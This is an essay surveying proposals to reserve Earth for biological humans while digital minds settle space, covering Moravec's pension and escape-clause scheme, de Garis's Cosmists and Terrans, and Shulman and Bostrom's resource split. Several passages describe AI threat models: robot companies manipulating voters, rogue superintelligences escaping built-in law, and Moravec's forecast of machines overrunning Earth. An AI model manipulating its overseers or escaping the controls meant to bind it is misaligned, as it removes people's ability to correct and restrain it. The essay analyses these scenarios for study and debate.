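# Proposals to reserve Earth for biological humans while digital minds expand into space

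## What would it mean to set Earth aside for biological humans?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) propose that humanity keep Earth, and perhaps some of the space around it, for biological humans, while minds that run on computers spread through the rest of the universe. In the simplest version, people on Earth go on living, having children and dying much as they do now. Around other stars, digital minds take planets apart to build computers, and live in greater numbers than any planet could support. The forum post *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests that once AI can do everything people can, "we might wall off the Earth, or the Solar system", and keep it for humans alone, forever.

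Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, trace the idea to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) and to *Robot* (1998), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec proposes letting AIs and enhanced humans pursue their own goals away from Earth and leaving the planet to everyone else. Their paper is the fullest academic treatment of the idea. They circulated a draft in 2022, and Baum (2026) lists the finished version in the April 2026 issue of *Futures*.

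### The two populations

A biological human, or unenhanced human, is a person with a living human body and brain that haven't been altered beyond roughly the range found in people alive today. This includes people who wear glasses or have been vaccinated, but not someone whose brain has been rebuilt to think a thousand times faster.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. It might be an AI that engineers designed or trained, or an upload, made by copying a particular human brain. Whether such a mind would feel anything is an open question, and definitions differ on whether a digital mind must be conscious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, defines a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. This includes simulated brains but excludes machines that feel nothing, however intelligent they are. Writers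 on an Earth reserve mostly use the term more loosely, for minds that may be conscious.

The experts gave a median probability of 90% that conscious digital minds are possible in principle, and 50% that someone will have created one by 2050. They thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital mind to be an AI built with machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already take the subject seriously.

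Digital minds might become superintelligences or super-beneficiaries. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A super-beneficiary is a being that gains far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) coined "super-beneficiary" in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* to replace the philosopher Robert Nozick's term "utility monster", which they thought might offend the beings it describes. Nozick's term refers to a creature that gains so much well-being from resources that a strict utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

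A mind can be superintelligent without being a super-beneficiary, since a brilliant machine could feel nothing. A fairly unintelligent machine could, in principle, be a super-beneficiary if it got great enjoyment from very little electricity. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways for a mind to become a super-beneficiary, some of which don't require an unusual psychology. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. With fast hardware, a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a human would also have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Caviola and Saad used the term for a more extreme case, a single mind with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. Most of their experts doubted that such minds would account for much of the total welfare capacity within a decade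 of the first digital mind.

### Why space suits machines, and why that does not settle the matter

Human bodies are suited to what the physicist Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, calls "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small planet". Anywhere else, people must bring their own air, pressure, warmth and food. A machine needs power, raw material and a way to shed heat. In an early prediction archived by Elon University, the writer Charles Platt wrote that robots need no air, are not disoriented by zero gravity, and are easy to shield from radiation. The asteroid belt would offer them plentiful minerals and no regulations.

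The advantage of digital minds over biological humans in space travel grows with distance. Tipler holds that no flesh-and-blood human will ever cross interstellar space. Unlike a body, a digital mind can travel as a signal. In a 2017 talk reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber said he expected AIs to travel by radio between receivers at the speed of light and to cover the whole galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

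Even if each population takes the places where it can live, they may still come into conflict, because digital minds have uses for the human share as well. Digital minds can copy themselves as fast as hardware becomes available, and Shulman and Bostrom expect their numbers to grow until they reach some other limit, such as natural resources. The nearest large supply of matter and energy is the Sun. Jessica Taylor (2025) points out in *On eating the sun* that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth and is only eight light-minutes away, while the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. That mass could potentially support a very large amount of computing. Taylor cites a physical limit from the physicist Seth Lloyd, by which the number of calculations a computer can perform each second is at most proportional to its energy, and by E = mc² nearly all of that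 energy is in its mass.

The Sun is also a source of power that already exists. Earth catches less than a billionth of its light, and almost all the rest escapes into space. Schmidhuber did not expect that waste to continue. The usual design for capturing much or all of the light is a Dyson swarm, a great number of collectors around the Sun. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would block Earth's sunlight too, unless its builders left a gap.

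### Four choices

Anyone who proposes a reserve has to decide where its border runs, who may live inside it, what happens outside it, and who enforces it. Baum and Owe name three variables that correspond roughly to the first three choices, and they deliberately leave the values open. They present the Earth-Cosmos Binary as a class of proposals with a common structure.

The border could run just above the atmosphere, around Earth and some neighbouring space, or around the Solar System. Baum and Owe consider borders as wide as the Milky Way, which is the limit Nick Bostrom set in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The choice among the smaller borders matters because only one around the Solar System would include the Sun. With a narrower border, residents would depend for light and warmth on a star that others own.

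The proposals differ on who could live on Earth. *Sanctuary for Humans* would admit only humans, and it frames the promise as one to people alive now, which leaves the position of their descendants a little unclear. Baum and Owe would keep Earth for humans and the rest of its existing life. Neither text specifies whether a resident could stay after having her brain enhanced, or whether a man who had himself uploaded and regretted it could come home to his family. Baum and Owe mention that people might merge with their machines, but set this aside to concentrate on futures in which something clearly replaces humans. They do say that life inside the reserve could change, as long as conditions there stay within some range.

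What happens outside the reserved area depends on whether digital minds are free to follow their own purposes, as in Moravec's scheme, or someone plans the outcome. Baum and Owe would have the outside undergo "radical optimization", which means rearranging things so thoroughly that they satisfy a chosen standard as well as possible. Their example is turning a planet into a giant mind that processes information, experiences well-being, or does both. The standard might be happiness, or a mixture such as happiness and biodiversity. In Bostrom's 2014 version, the standard is pleasure, and almost everything beyond the Milky Way becomes "hedonium", matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible. Under any of these plans, whoever sets the standard also decides what sort of minds will exist there, if any.

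The remaining choice is the guarantor, meaning whoever or whatever enforces the border. Baum and Owe do not include it among their three variables, but Shulman and Bostrom regard it as the greater challenge. They find it fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well, but hard to devise an arrangement that stops one side from trampling the other later on. The arrangement would have to last indefinitely, with humans outnumbered and much slower.

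One possible guarantor of the reserve is a singleton, a single decision-making power with no rival able to overrule it. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists effective control over taxation and the allocation of territory among its powers, which would include setting Earth aside. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that stays out of sight and enforces only a few background conditions. Bostrom adds that a world government on Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies lie within reach. A government of Earth's humans would therefore not qualify once digital minds in space ran their own affairs. To guarantee the reserve, a singleton would have to hold power both on Earth and in space.

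Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a large majority of digital minds could instead guarantee the arrangement, by wanting it to continue and designing their successors to want it too. Law, trade and a balance of power among many parties might also protect the arrangement.

### Should, could and would

The literature contains three kinds of claim about an Earth reserve, and writers slide between them easily.

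Baum and Owe argue that if people gain the power to remake the cosmos, they should preserve Earth and its surroundings and remake the rest. This is a moral claim, so it could be correct even if nobody ever acts on it, and anyone who disputes it has to argue about what is valuable.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, describes a bargain that humans could make with an AI that does not share their values. In a future where humans keep control, they give some planets to a simulated AI of that kind. In return, an AI that has taken control spares Earth. The argument depends on what each side has to offer and why either would keep its word.

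Some bargains in this literature are only between people. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), imagine a deal between environmentalists, who want to preserve natural ecosystems, and total utilitarians, who want as much joy as possible to exist anywhere. The environmentalists get Earth and the utilitarians get distant galaxies. Any digital minds in those galaxies would be something the utilitarians want to create, and would take no part in making the deal.

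Tipler predicts that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back", because they will have the entire universe to expand into and no reason to fight over one planet. He compares Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humanity began, and says nobody wants to return there. Humans would be left with Earth without anyone having to set up or police a reserve. But he also expects the Sun to engulf the planet one day, and says any humans still there who want to live will have to become uploads.

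Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. If Tipler is right about AIs, no one needs to guarantee a reserve, at least until the Sun threatens Earth. Baum and Owe may still be right about what people ought to do even if Tipler is wrong, but then someone will have to make it happen despite resistance.

The three are easy to confuse because they all rely on the size of space. In a proposal, the point is that sparing Earth sacrifices very little of whatever the rest of the cosmos is for. In a bargain, it is that one side can concede Earth while giving up little. In a prediction like Tipler's, it is that AIs will not want Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) addresses only this last use in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replying that even a very rich agent does not give away a tiny sum for a purpose it has no interest in.

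### One star among how many?

Baum and Owe, using figures from the European Space Agency, put the number of stars in the Milky Way at between 100 billion and 1 trillion. The estimate for the number of galaxies in the universe is the same. A reserve the size of the Solar System would take one of at least 100 billion stars in this galaxy. Reserving the whole Milky Way would take a similarly small share of the universe's galaxies.

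If every galaxy had as many stars as the Milky Way, the universe would hold between 10²² and 10²⁴ stars. The true number is probably lower because many galaxies are much smaller. The universe is also expanding, so no ship or signal sent from Earth could reach the most distant galaxies. Life from Earth has so far made almost no use of the rest of the universe. Five probes are leaving the Solar System: Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2, and New Horizons.

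*Sanctuary for Humans* supposes that a septillion (10²⁴) star systems might be available. That is the top of the range for the whole universe, so it is almost certainly too high for the part that anyone could reach. Even if it is too high by a factor of a million, the reserve would take only one of 10¹⁸ systems.

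## What did Hans Moravec propose, and who took up the idea?

Hans Moravec worked out his plan for Earth at Carnegie Mellon University, well before *Robot*, the 1998 book that Baum and Owe cite. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec 1993) includes details such as the pension each human would draw and the terms on which a person could stop being legally human. Moravec repeated most of this almost word for word in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), and reused the 1993 title for chapter 5 of *Robot*.

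Moravec expected robots to develop through four generations of about ten years each. The first, from 2000 to 2010, would have roughly the brain power of a reptile, and the fourth, from 2030 to 2040, would reason like people. He had written in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that as machines grew smarter, "space will be theirs".

Moravec worried that robots would outcompete humans economically on Earth. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes a passage of *Robot* that compares humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. In a completely free market, Moravec argued, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could hold this off, "perhaps for a long while", by collecting taxes.

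### A pension from birth

The taxes would also keep money circulating. Moravec reasoned that once robots run farming and manufacturing, nearly all people will earn a living by serving or amusing one another. They will spend their earnings on food and goods from the robot industries, but robots won't buy their services in return. In the extreme case, without the taxes, warehouses would fill with necessities that people have no money to buy.

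People who own shares in automated industries would still have an income. But Moravec doubted that a majority with plenty of free time and the vote would tolerate a small class of hereditary owners. He mentions that James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed in the early 1980s to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec's own plan builds on the American social security system, which already moves money from workers to retirees. He expected social security to need a subsidy from general taxes as the baby boomers retired. Governments could enlarge the subsidy with taxes on robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age to birth.

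Moravec chose the word "pension" deliberately, because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". He told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that he favoured redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes", since even the best human workers would be no match for the machines. He also told Blair that he wanted international rules to make any robot company that settled in a poor country pay taxes to the people living there.

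Moravec's closest existing examples of this future were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do. He expected big cities and large countries to lose importance, and people to live in small "tribes" that tax the companies and share the proceeds as a pension. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away, so competition between tribes would limit the pension.

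### Obedient companies

Only humans would vote. Moravec saw no reason to extend the vote to robots, and called it "one of the very few advantages humans retain". The electorate's main job would be to make sure the companies kept paying. He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in what he called "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination, whereas engineers can build a robot to enjoy its role.

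Voters could determine what the companies want, so they would not have to rely on punishment alone. In Moravec's design, the mind of a robot company has an immensely intelligent part that makes plans and a much simpler part that judges them, marking each possible outcome as good or bad. Humans would write corporate law into the judging part, including human rights and antitrust rules, with weights to settle conflicts between them. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat. Moravec still expected some "creative interpretations" and allowed for a period of adjustment while people corrected the wording.

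Moravec also predicts that, to win customers, the companies will build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer people with small cues and nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". This could undermine human control of the companies, because their customers are also the voters who set the taxes and amend the law. A company that can steer what people buy can probably steer how they vote, and Moravec mentions no clause that would forbid it.

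### The price of leaving the species

Corporate law would bind the robot companies because it would be written into their motives, which can't be done with human beings. Moravec thought it would become possible to replace every part of a person's body and brain with something better. A person altered this way might be as powerful as a robot company but have no inbuilt law.

Moravec saw problems with both banning and allowing such conversions. If governments banned them, some people would convert in secret, and he feared "very ugly confrontations" when the authorities found out. If governments allowed them, enormously powerful former humans might trample the planet on purpose or by accident.

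Moravec's compromise was to let people on Earth improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human, and with it the pension, the vote, the protection of the corporate police and the right to live on Earth. In return, the person would get a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom there, "without further help or hindrance from home". As a concession, the electorate might let a person leave behind a copy, psychologically altered to prefer staying, while a bolder version emigrated.

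Moravec called the emigrants "Exes", a word he used for both former humans and former companies. High taxes on large or dangerous plants would push companies' research into space, where a small "seed" colony on an asteroid could grow into a facility of almost any size. The facility would send product designs home by radio. If the parent company failed, its research division would be left in space with no owner and become an Ex.

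Moravec set the border of the reserve close to Earth. He suggested that the Moon might be off limits, especially to projects that would change how it looks, but he left the asteroids open to industry. He expected some Exes to claim territory near the Sun, outside the border.

In his review *We, robots?* (1999), Christopher Dewdney writes that Moravec's regulations are all "methods to get superintelligences off the earth and into space". This fits the escape clause and the tax on dangerous plants, but less so the pension, which is meant to keep humans alive among machines that stay on Earth.

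### Who guards the border?

Moravec relied on the robot companies themselves to enforce the arrangement. He expected that accidents, unforeseen interactions or human malice would occasionally produce a rogue company or robot with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. "Police" clauses in the core of every company's law would make the others act together against it, first by refusing it services and then by force if that was not enough. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large split into competitors, so that no single rogue could easily overpower the rest.

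This is fairly plausible on Earth, where every company has the law built in. Rogues should be rare, and each would face many law-abiding companies of similar ability. For dangers from elsewhere in the Solar System, the 1993 essay adds only that the police clauses "might be expanded in scope to support a planetary defense".

The conditions that allow the police to function on Earth no longer hold in space. Ex-humans start out with no binding law. Ex-companies have inbuilt laws, but these will rarely apply so far from people and taxes. Ex-companies will also keep redesigning themselves, with no human voters to direct the changes, and Moravec expected the laws to matter less and less as they did so. Most inhabitants of space would then be outlaws, and few companies would still have working police clauses.

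He also wrote that the frontier would "develop more rapidly than Earth's tame economy" because it is less restricted and more competitive. If that difference lasts, a head start for Earth's defenders only delays the point at which the Exes catch up. For example, if the defenders begin a thousand times as strong as all the Exes together and double their strength every two years, while the Exes double theirs every year, the Exes catch up in about 20 years. If the defenders begin a million times as strong, the Exes take about 40 years. These figures are invented, but for any two steady rates of growth, multiplying the head start by a thousand adds only a fixed number of years.

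Earth would have some help in space from the research divisions of companies still in business, which would keep their inbuilt laws and their ties to the planet and could watch the frontier from close by. But these divisions would be supporting parent companies that pay heavy taxes, and the antitrust clauses would break them up if they grew too large. The restrictions that make them safe for humans would also keep them small, while Moravec thought some Exes might reach the size of planets. Earth would also be paying severance to people who left to join the Exes, although Moravec did not expect many of these latecomers to do well.

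Moravec described the Exes' world as an ecology in which an entity that falls behind "is likely to be eaten", and another uses its matter, energy and useful thoughts for its own purposes. He wrote that this might routinely happen to humans who wait too long to leave Earth. A lucky few might escape, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Anyone relying on his planetary defence has to explain why Earth, with far more matter and energy to take, would be safer than a newly arrived homesteader.

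Moravec gave some reasons for hope. He thought ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law and ex-humans would probably stay decent. Exes would live a very long time and remember billions of acquaintances, so a reputation for honesty would be very valuable. This is a good argument that Exes would trade honestly with each other. But concern for reputation would protect humans on Earth much less, because they would have little to offer and most Exes would have no agreement with them to break. Moravec also expected Darwinian selection to change the Exes' deepest principles over time, so decency would last only if it helped decent Exes survive.

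### What Moravec expected to become of Earth

In 1995 Charles Platt raised some of these difficulties with Moravec for *Wired*. In *Superhumanism*, Platt reports objecting that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first set, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and their laws, and he thought this work would occupy the best minds of the 21st century.

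He then described how the arrangement would end. A company goes out of business, and its research division, left unsupervised in space, becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competing machines turn all the nearby material into more machines and use all the available sunlight. Because intelligence is the most useful trait, they shrink their working parts and turn ever more of their matter into computers, until the whole region is a glowing mass of thought that expands toward Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", because people would not understand what was happening to them.

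Moravec did not regard this as a complete loss. He told Platt that the machines would be interested in humans as their ancestors, and could recreate the entire civilization in simulation, atom by atom, using very few resources. In a draft of his next book, printed with Blair's interview, he estimated that the information capacity of one human body, used as efficiently as physics allows, could hold the living worlds of a thousand galaxies. The expanding computer could therefore record everything it absorbed. The people inside would go on living "as if nothing had happened", unaware that they had become simulations.

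Even if Moravec was right, nobody would still live on Earth in a human body. The simulated people would be digital minds in someone else's computer. They might lead good lives, and he thought they would be more secure than before, but an Earth reserve is meant to let people stay as they are.

*Robot* has the same ending. Fehlinger (2001) quotes passages from it in a mailing list post, *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*. On page 154, in a section called "Coddling Earth", Moravec writes that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever", and that sooner or later something from among the Exes will "come back to bite". In his own synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he says only that "tame" superintelligences could protect and support humans "for a while", and adds that the future belongs to the "wild" ones.

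The synopsis also states that the book's chapters "mix predictions with suggested actions", which helps to explain why people have read Moravec so differently. He wanted people to adopt the pension, the escape clause and the police clauses, but he expected Earth to fall even if they carried these out well. The magazine Booklist (1998) wrote that the Exes would leave an Earth "preserved as a nature refuge", which describes the suggested actions and leaves out the prediction. Joy gave more weight to the prediction and concluded that in Moravec's view humans "clearly face extinction".

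Joy's summary is closer to what Moravec believed, though Moravec disliked the word "extinction". He thought of the robots as humanity's children, and their takeover as no more an extinction than one generation replacing another. He wrote in the synopsis that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He was much blunter in 1993, when, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *The Extropian Creed*, he told the writer Mark Dery that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

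Moravec designed the best-known early version of an Earth reserve, but he meant it as a temporary place for humanity to retire. He gave no date for its end, and "a long while" could mean centuries. People who want Earth reserved permanently can borrow his rules about who may live there, but they will need another way to guarantee the reserve, because he did not believe his own would last.

### Cosmists and Terrans

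Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who led a group trying to build artificial brains at Utah State University, expected people to go to war before any such arrangement could begin. He circulated a second version of his manuscript as *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) and published it as a book in 2005. He uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a godlike machine. In a later paper with the same title, he puts its mental capacities at trillions of trillions of times the human level.

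De Garis predicted that the question of whether to build artilects would dominate world politics later this century. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he calls those in favour Cosmists, from "cosmos", and those against Terrans, from "terra", the earth. For Cosmists the project is close to a religion, and they believe humanity's destiny is to create the next dominant species. Terrans fear that an advanced artilect might decide, "for whatever reason", that humans are inferior pests and exterminate them. Those who believe this could come to see killing the Cosmists as the lesser evil. De Garis expected the resulting war to kill billions.

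The names suggest a peaceful settlement in which the Cosmists take the cosmos and the Terrans keep Earth. Fandom's *Hugo de Garis*, an entry in a wiki about transhumanism, defines Cosmism as a philosophy that favours building strong AI and "ultimately leaving the planet Earth to the Terrans". After *Wired* interviewed de Garis, Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, wrote that de Garis's future was somewhat like Moravec's, with the Cosmists escaping from an Earth that Terrans dominate. Finney also recalled that Moravec had expected such a split to be stable only temporarily.

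In Moravec's plan, voters on Earth agree to the emigration and pay for it, whereas de Garis predicts that the two sides will fight because Terrans will not accept anyone building artilects at all. Moving the project into space does little to answer their objection, because they fear what a vastly superior mind might later decide to do, and it could decide the same thing from the asteroid belt. Moravec's own forecast supports this fear, since his Exes do eventually come back for Earth. A Terran who believed that forecast would have good reason to stop the Cosmists from leaving while humans still could.

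Other researchers did not take the war de Garis predicted very seriously. Fandom quotes Chris Malcolm, who called such stories "entertaining science fiction horror stories", and Kevin Warwick, who compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films. De Garis's death toll does depend on a long chain of guesses, but the Terrans could object to a split without believing it, because they would only need to distrust the border.

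De Garis also named a third camp, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Moravec wrote his escape clause for such people. He could offer them money and a home in space because he assumed that the voters who stayed behind would be content to see them go. De Garis's Terrans would have to accept the same payment and departure for neighbours they had watched turn into the artilects they fear.

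## Why would people who want a future of digital minds leave Earth to humans?

Moravec wanted to get powerful machines away from people, but for someone who hopes that digital minds will fill the universe, people are the obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom accept that once there are super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do, a simple utilitarianism implies that humans should hand over everything and die out when they are no longer useful. They recommend sharing anyway, because digital minds would give up very little by doing so.

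### One part in ten thousand

They compare three policies. Humans could get all resources, or super-beneficiaries could get all of them, or super-beneficiaries could get 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

To a total utilitarian, giving humans a ten-thousandth of all resources and super-beneficiaries the rest is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Twice the energy runs twice as many happy minds, so giving up that share loses at most about a ten-thousandth of the value. Shulman and Bostrom think this split may also be "90+% as desirable" to ordinary humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so large that a ten-thousandth of it would far exceed what humanity owns today.

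If both figures are right, each side can avoid a large risk by giving up a small part of what it wants. If the alternative is a winner-take-all contest, supporters of super-beneficiaries should prefer the split unless their chance of winning is above 99.99%, and humans should prefer it unless theirs is above 90%. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* makes the same point with deep ecologists, who value wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want less suffering in it. If they agree to reduce suffering in the ways that disturb nature least, each side gets a value of 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

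A utilitarian who expects to win easily might still share with humans because they doubt their own judgment. Shulman and Bostrom think it is reasonable to set something aside for existing humans even if you believe super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of it. They point out that people already accept protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

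The proposal would give humans a share of resources without specifying a territory. That share could be Earth, a distant cluster of galaxies or simply an income. Earth would be a modest choice, since 0.01% of the Solar System's mass is about 33 Earths, and 0.01% of the Milky Way's stars is at least ten million stars.

### Where does the 90% come from?

Shulman and Bostrom do not derive the 90% figure. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for the research firm Arb Research, objects that the argument "is not spelled out". The post suggests that Shulman and Bostrom may have diminishing returns in mind, so that beyond some high standard of living, more resources help people very little.

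How small a share would be enough for humans depends on how their welfare rises with resources. A common assumption is that welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. If total wealth grew 10¹²-fold and the number of humans stayed fixed, humans who owned everything would gain twelve tenfold increases. A 0.01% share is smaller by a factor of 10⁴, so it would give them eight, which is 67% of the maximum welfare gain from today's level. In general, if wealth grows 10ⁿ-fold, a 0.01% share provides (n − 4)/n of the maximum gain, which reaches 90% only when n is 40.

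Energy gives a rough idea of how much growth that is. According to *How to make the future better*, resources within the Solar System could supply about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that falls on Earth. People now use about a ten-thousandth as much energy as that sunlight provides, so capturing all the Sun's light would multiply their supply about 10¹³ times. The table assumes that wealth grows in proportion to energy and that every star is as bright as the Sun. The second assumption overstates the available energy, since most stars are dimmer.

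| Energy supply | Growth from today | Value to humans of a 0.01% share, compared with having everything |
|---|---|---|
| About a twentieth of the Sun's light | 10¹² | 8/12 = 67% |
| All of the Sun's light | 10¹³ | 9/13 = 69% |
| 100 billion stars (a low count for the Milky Way) | 10²⁴ | 20/24 = 83% |
| 10²² stars | 10³⁵ | 31/35 = 89% |
| 10²⁷ stars | 10⁴⁰ | 36/40 = 90% |

The last row needs a thousand times more stars than the highest estimate for the whole universe. Better technology might make up the difference. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. That is 10⁴⁸ times today's population of about 10¹⁰, and with that much growth the share would be worth 92%. But much of this growth comes from counting simulated lives, which need far fewer resources than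 a person with a body can live on.

On a logarithmic curve, the 90% figure is nearly right for an economy that spans the universe, but much too high for one confined to the Solar System. Even in the universe-sized case, it doesn't apply to an Earth reserve, because a ten-thousandth of 10²² stars is 10¹⁸ stars. If humans kept only the Solar System, they would get 13/35 of the maximum, or 37%. If they kept only Earth and the sunlight that falls on it, they would get 4/35, or 11%.

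The result changes a great deal if human wants have a limit. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds 7% less welfare than the doubling before it. No fortune can then be worth more than about 14 times the first doubling. On this curve, a 0.01% share after 10¹²-fold growth is worth 90% of having everything, as Shulman and Bostrom say. The Solar System alone would give people about 96% of the welfare they could get from 10²² stars, and Earth's sunlight alone about 62%. The 7% is invented, but it shows that a small departure from a logarithmic curve is enough to change the result this much.

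The result also depends on what counts as zero. Today's level is an odd choice when one of the policies would let humanity die out. Suppose instead that zero is death, and each tenfold increase in wealth still adds one unit. Many people would refuse a 30% risk of dying in exchange for 10¹² times their present wealth. Anyone who would refuse must value their present life at more than 28 units. For them, the 0.01% share, which still multiplies their wealth by 10⁸, is worth at least (28 + 8)/(28 + 12), or 90%, as much as the whole, even if their wants have no limit.

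The 90% therefore depends mostly on what people want, and less on the size of the universe than it seems to. It is plausible if people mainly want to survive in comfort, but much less so if they keep finding new uses for galaxies, or if they want as many humans as possible, in which case 0.01% of the resources might be worth little more than 0.01% of the maximum. Bostrom raised the first of these worries in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, where, according to the Arb Research post, he suggested that future technology might offer humans new and very resource-intensive ways of being happy.

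### A preserve the size of a galaxy

Bostrom had made a similar proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he did name a territory. He considers building an AI to do whatever is morally right (pp. 219–220), and supposes that the correct morality is a form of utilitarianism that permits an act only if no other act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium. Bostrom writes that "a likely consequence is that we all die", since human brains are an inefficient way of producing pleasure.

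Bostrom suggests setting aside "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", which would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Humans and other animals could live in the preserve, in civilizations that last for billions of years. They could also "develop into beatific posthuman spirits", so he is not reserving the galaxy for unenhanced humans.

Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer the preserve, and he admits that preferring it means not always putting moral permissibility first. He maintains only that the choice is "consistent with placing great weight on morality". Baum and Owe write that he "advocates for this proposal", which is stronger than what he says in the passage.

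In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Häggström (2014) shares Bostrom's preference for a human preserve but disputes the claim that this preference fits with taking morality very seriously. He imagines Bostrom writing the last lines of the AI's program and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. Häggström considers the other galaxies irrelevant because the choice doesn't affect them. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, and Häggström asks whether that would not dwarf every immoral act ever committed on Earth. He compares defending the choice because the loss is a small fraction of the total with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

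Häggström's example shows a difference between Bostrom's two proposals. The programmer in the example already controls the outcome and has nobody to bargain with. Sparing the Milky Way gains him nothing by the standards of the morality he is programming, so his only excuse is that it is such a small fraction of the whole. In the 2020 paper, neither side knows yet who will be in control, and a utilitarian who offers humans 0.01% gets a better chance at the other 99.99%. This is a much better reason to share, but it lasts only as long as the uncertainty does. A side that knows it has won would gain nothing by sharing, so the means of keeping such a bargain matter a great deal.

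### A refuge to think in

*Sanctuary for Humans* has a different reason for sparing Earth, which is that it might help people choose a better future for everywhere else.

The post assumes that researchers make AI safe and that humans then decide what to do with the universe. They might fill it with people much like themselves, or with something very strange. If a simulated life is worth as much as a physical one and takes far fewer resources, and if the number of lives matters, the strange future could be thousands or millions of times better. The post argues that people would struggle to judge this fairly because they have a strong incentive to settle on values under which they survive: "It's hard to reason with a gun pointed at your head." People might also refuse to consider the question because they suspect that whoever is in charge would be glad to do without humans for no good reason.

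A promise of permanent sanctuary to everyone alive would let them decide about the future without fearing for their lives. It would reserve only one planet or one star system, and if people then made even a slightly better decision about all the others, the gain would far outweigh the loss.

This is a clever argument, and the arithmetic is hard to fault. Its weak point is that a promise reduces fear only as far as people believe it, and nobody today can enforce this one. Someone who thinks it has an even chance of being kept still faces half the threat. She also has a new reason to oppose creating digital minds, since they would have the power to break the promise. Instead of persuading herself that digital minds would be worthless, she may persuade herself that they would be treacherous. People who are keen on digital minds have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate how reliable the promise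 is.

Even this might be an improvement, because evidence can bear on whether a particular guarantee would hold, and it is much less clear what evidence could settle the value of a simulated life. The post also assumes that safe and very capable AI already exists, which might be able to enforce the promise before anyone decides about the rest of the universe. That order matters because people may be able to think calmly about other galaxies once the guarantee is working, but they would have good reason to be afraid if digital minds were spreading before then.

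For today's debates, it might be enough to ask people to imagine that they and everyone they love will be safe, and then to say what should happen a billion light-years away. A survey could include that assurance for some people and omit it for others. If both groups gave the same answers, fear for their own lives was probably not what was distorting their judgment.

### Dividing space by agreement

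More recent writers have extended the idea from one bargain between humans and digital minds to a general division of space among people with different values. Such a division works best when people want different places, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's bargain in which environmentalists keep Earth. Their *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives a larger example, in which a majority with ordinary moral views takes the Milky Way and a small group of total utilitarians takes every other galaxy it can reach. They add that some groups might care more about resources in our Solar System than about those in distant galaxies, while others don't mind where theirs are, which is a good basis for a trade.

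The essay *Stratified Utopia* divides the cosmos into shells centred on Earth, with the most ordinary values satisfied on Earth and stranger ones further out. Some ordinary values can't be satisfied elsewhere, because a copy of Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges around another star would not be the same place. People on Earth still drive to school, work ordinary jobs and go to parties at the weekend, but there is no factory farming or extreme poverty. The outermost shells may contain nothing that a human would recognise as a mind.

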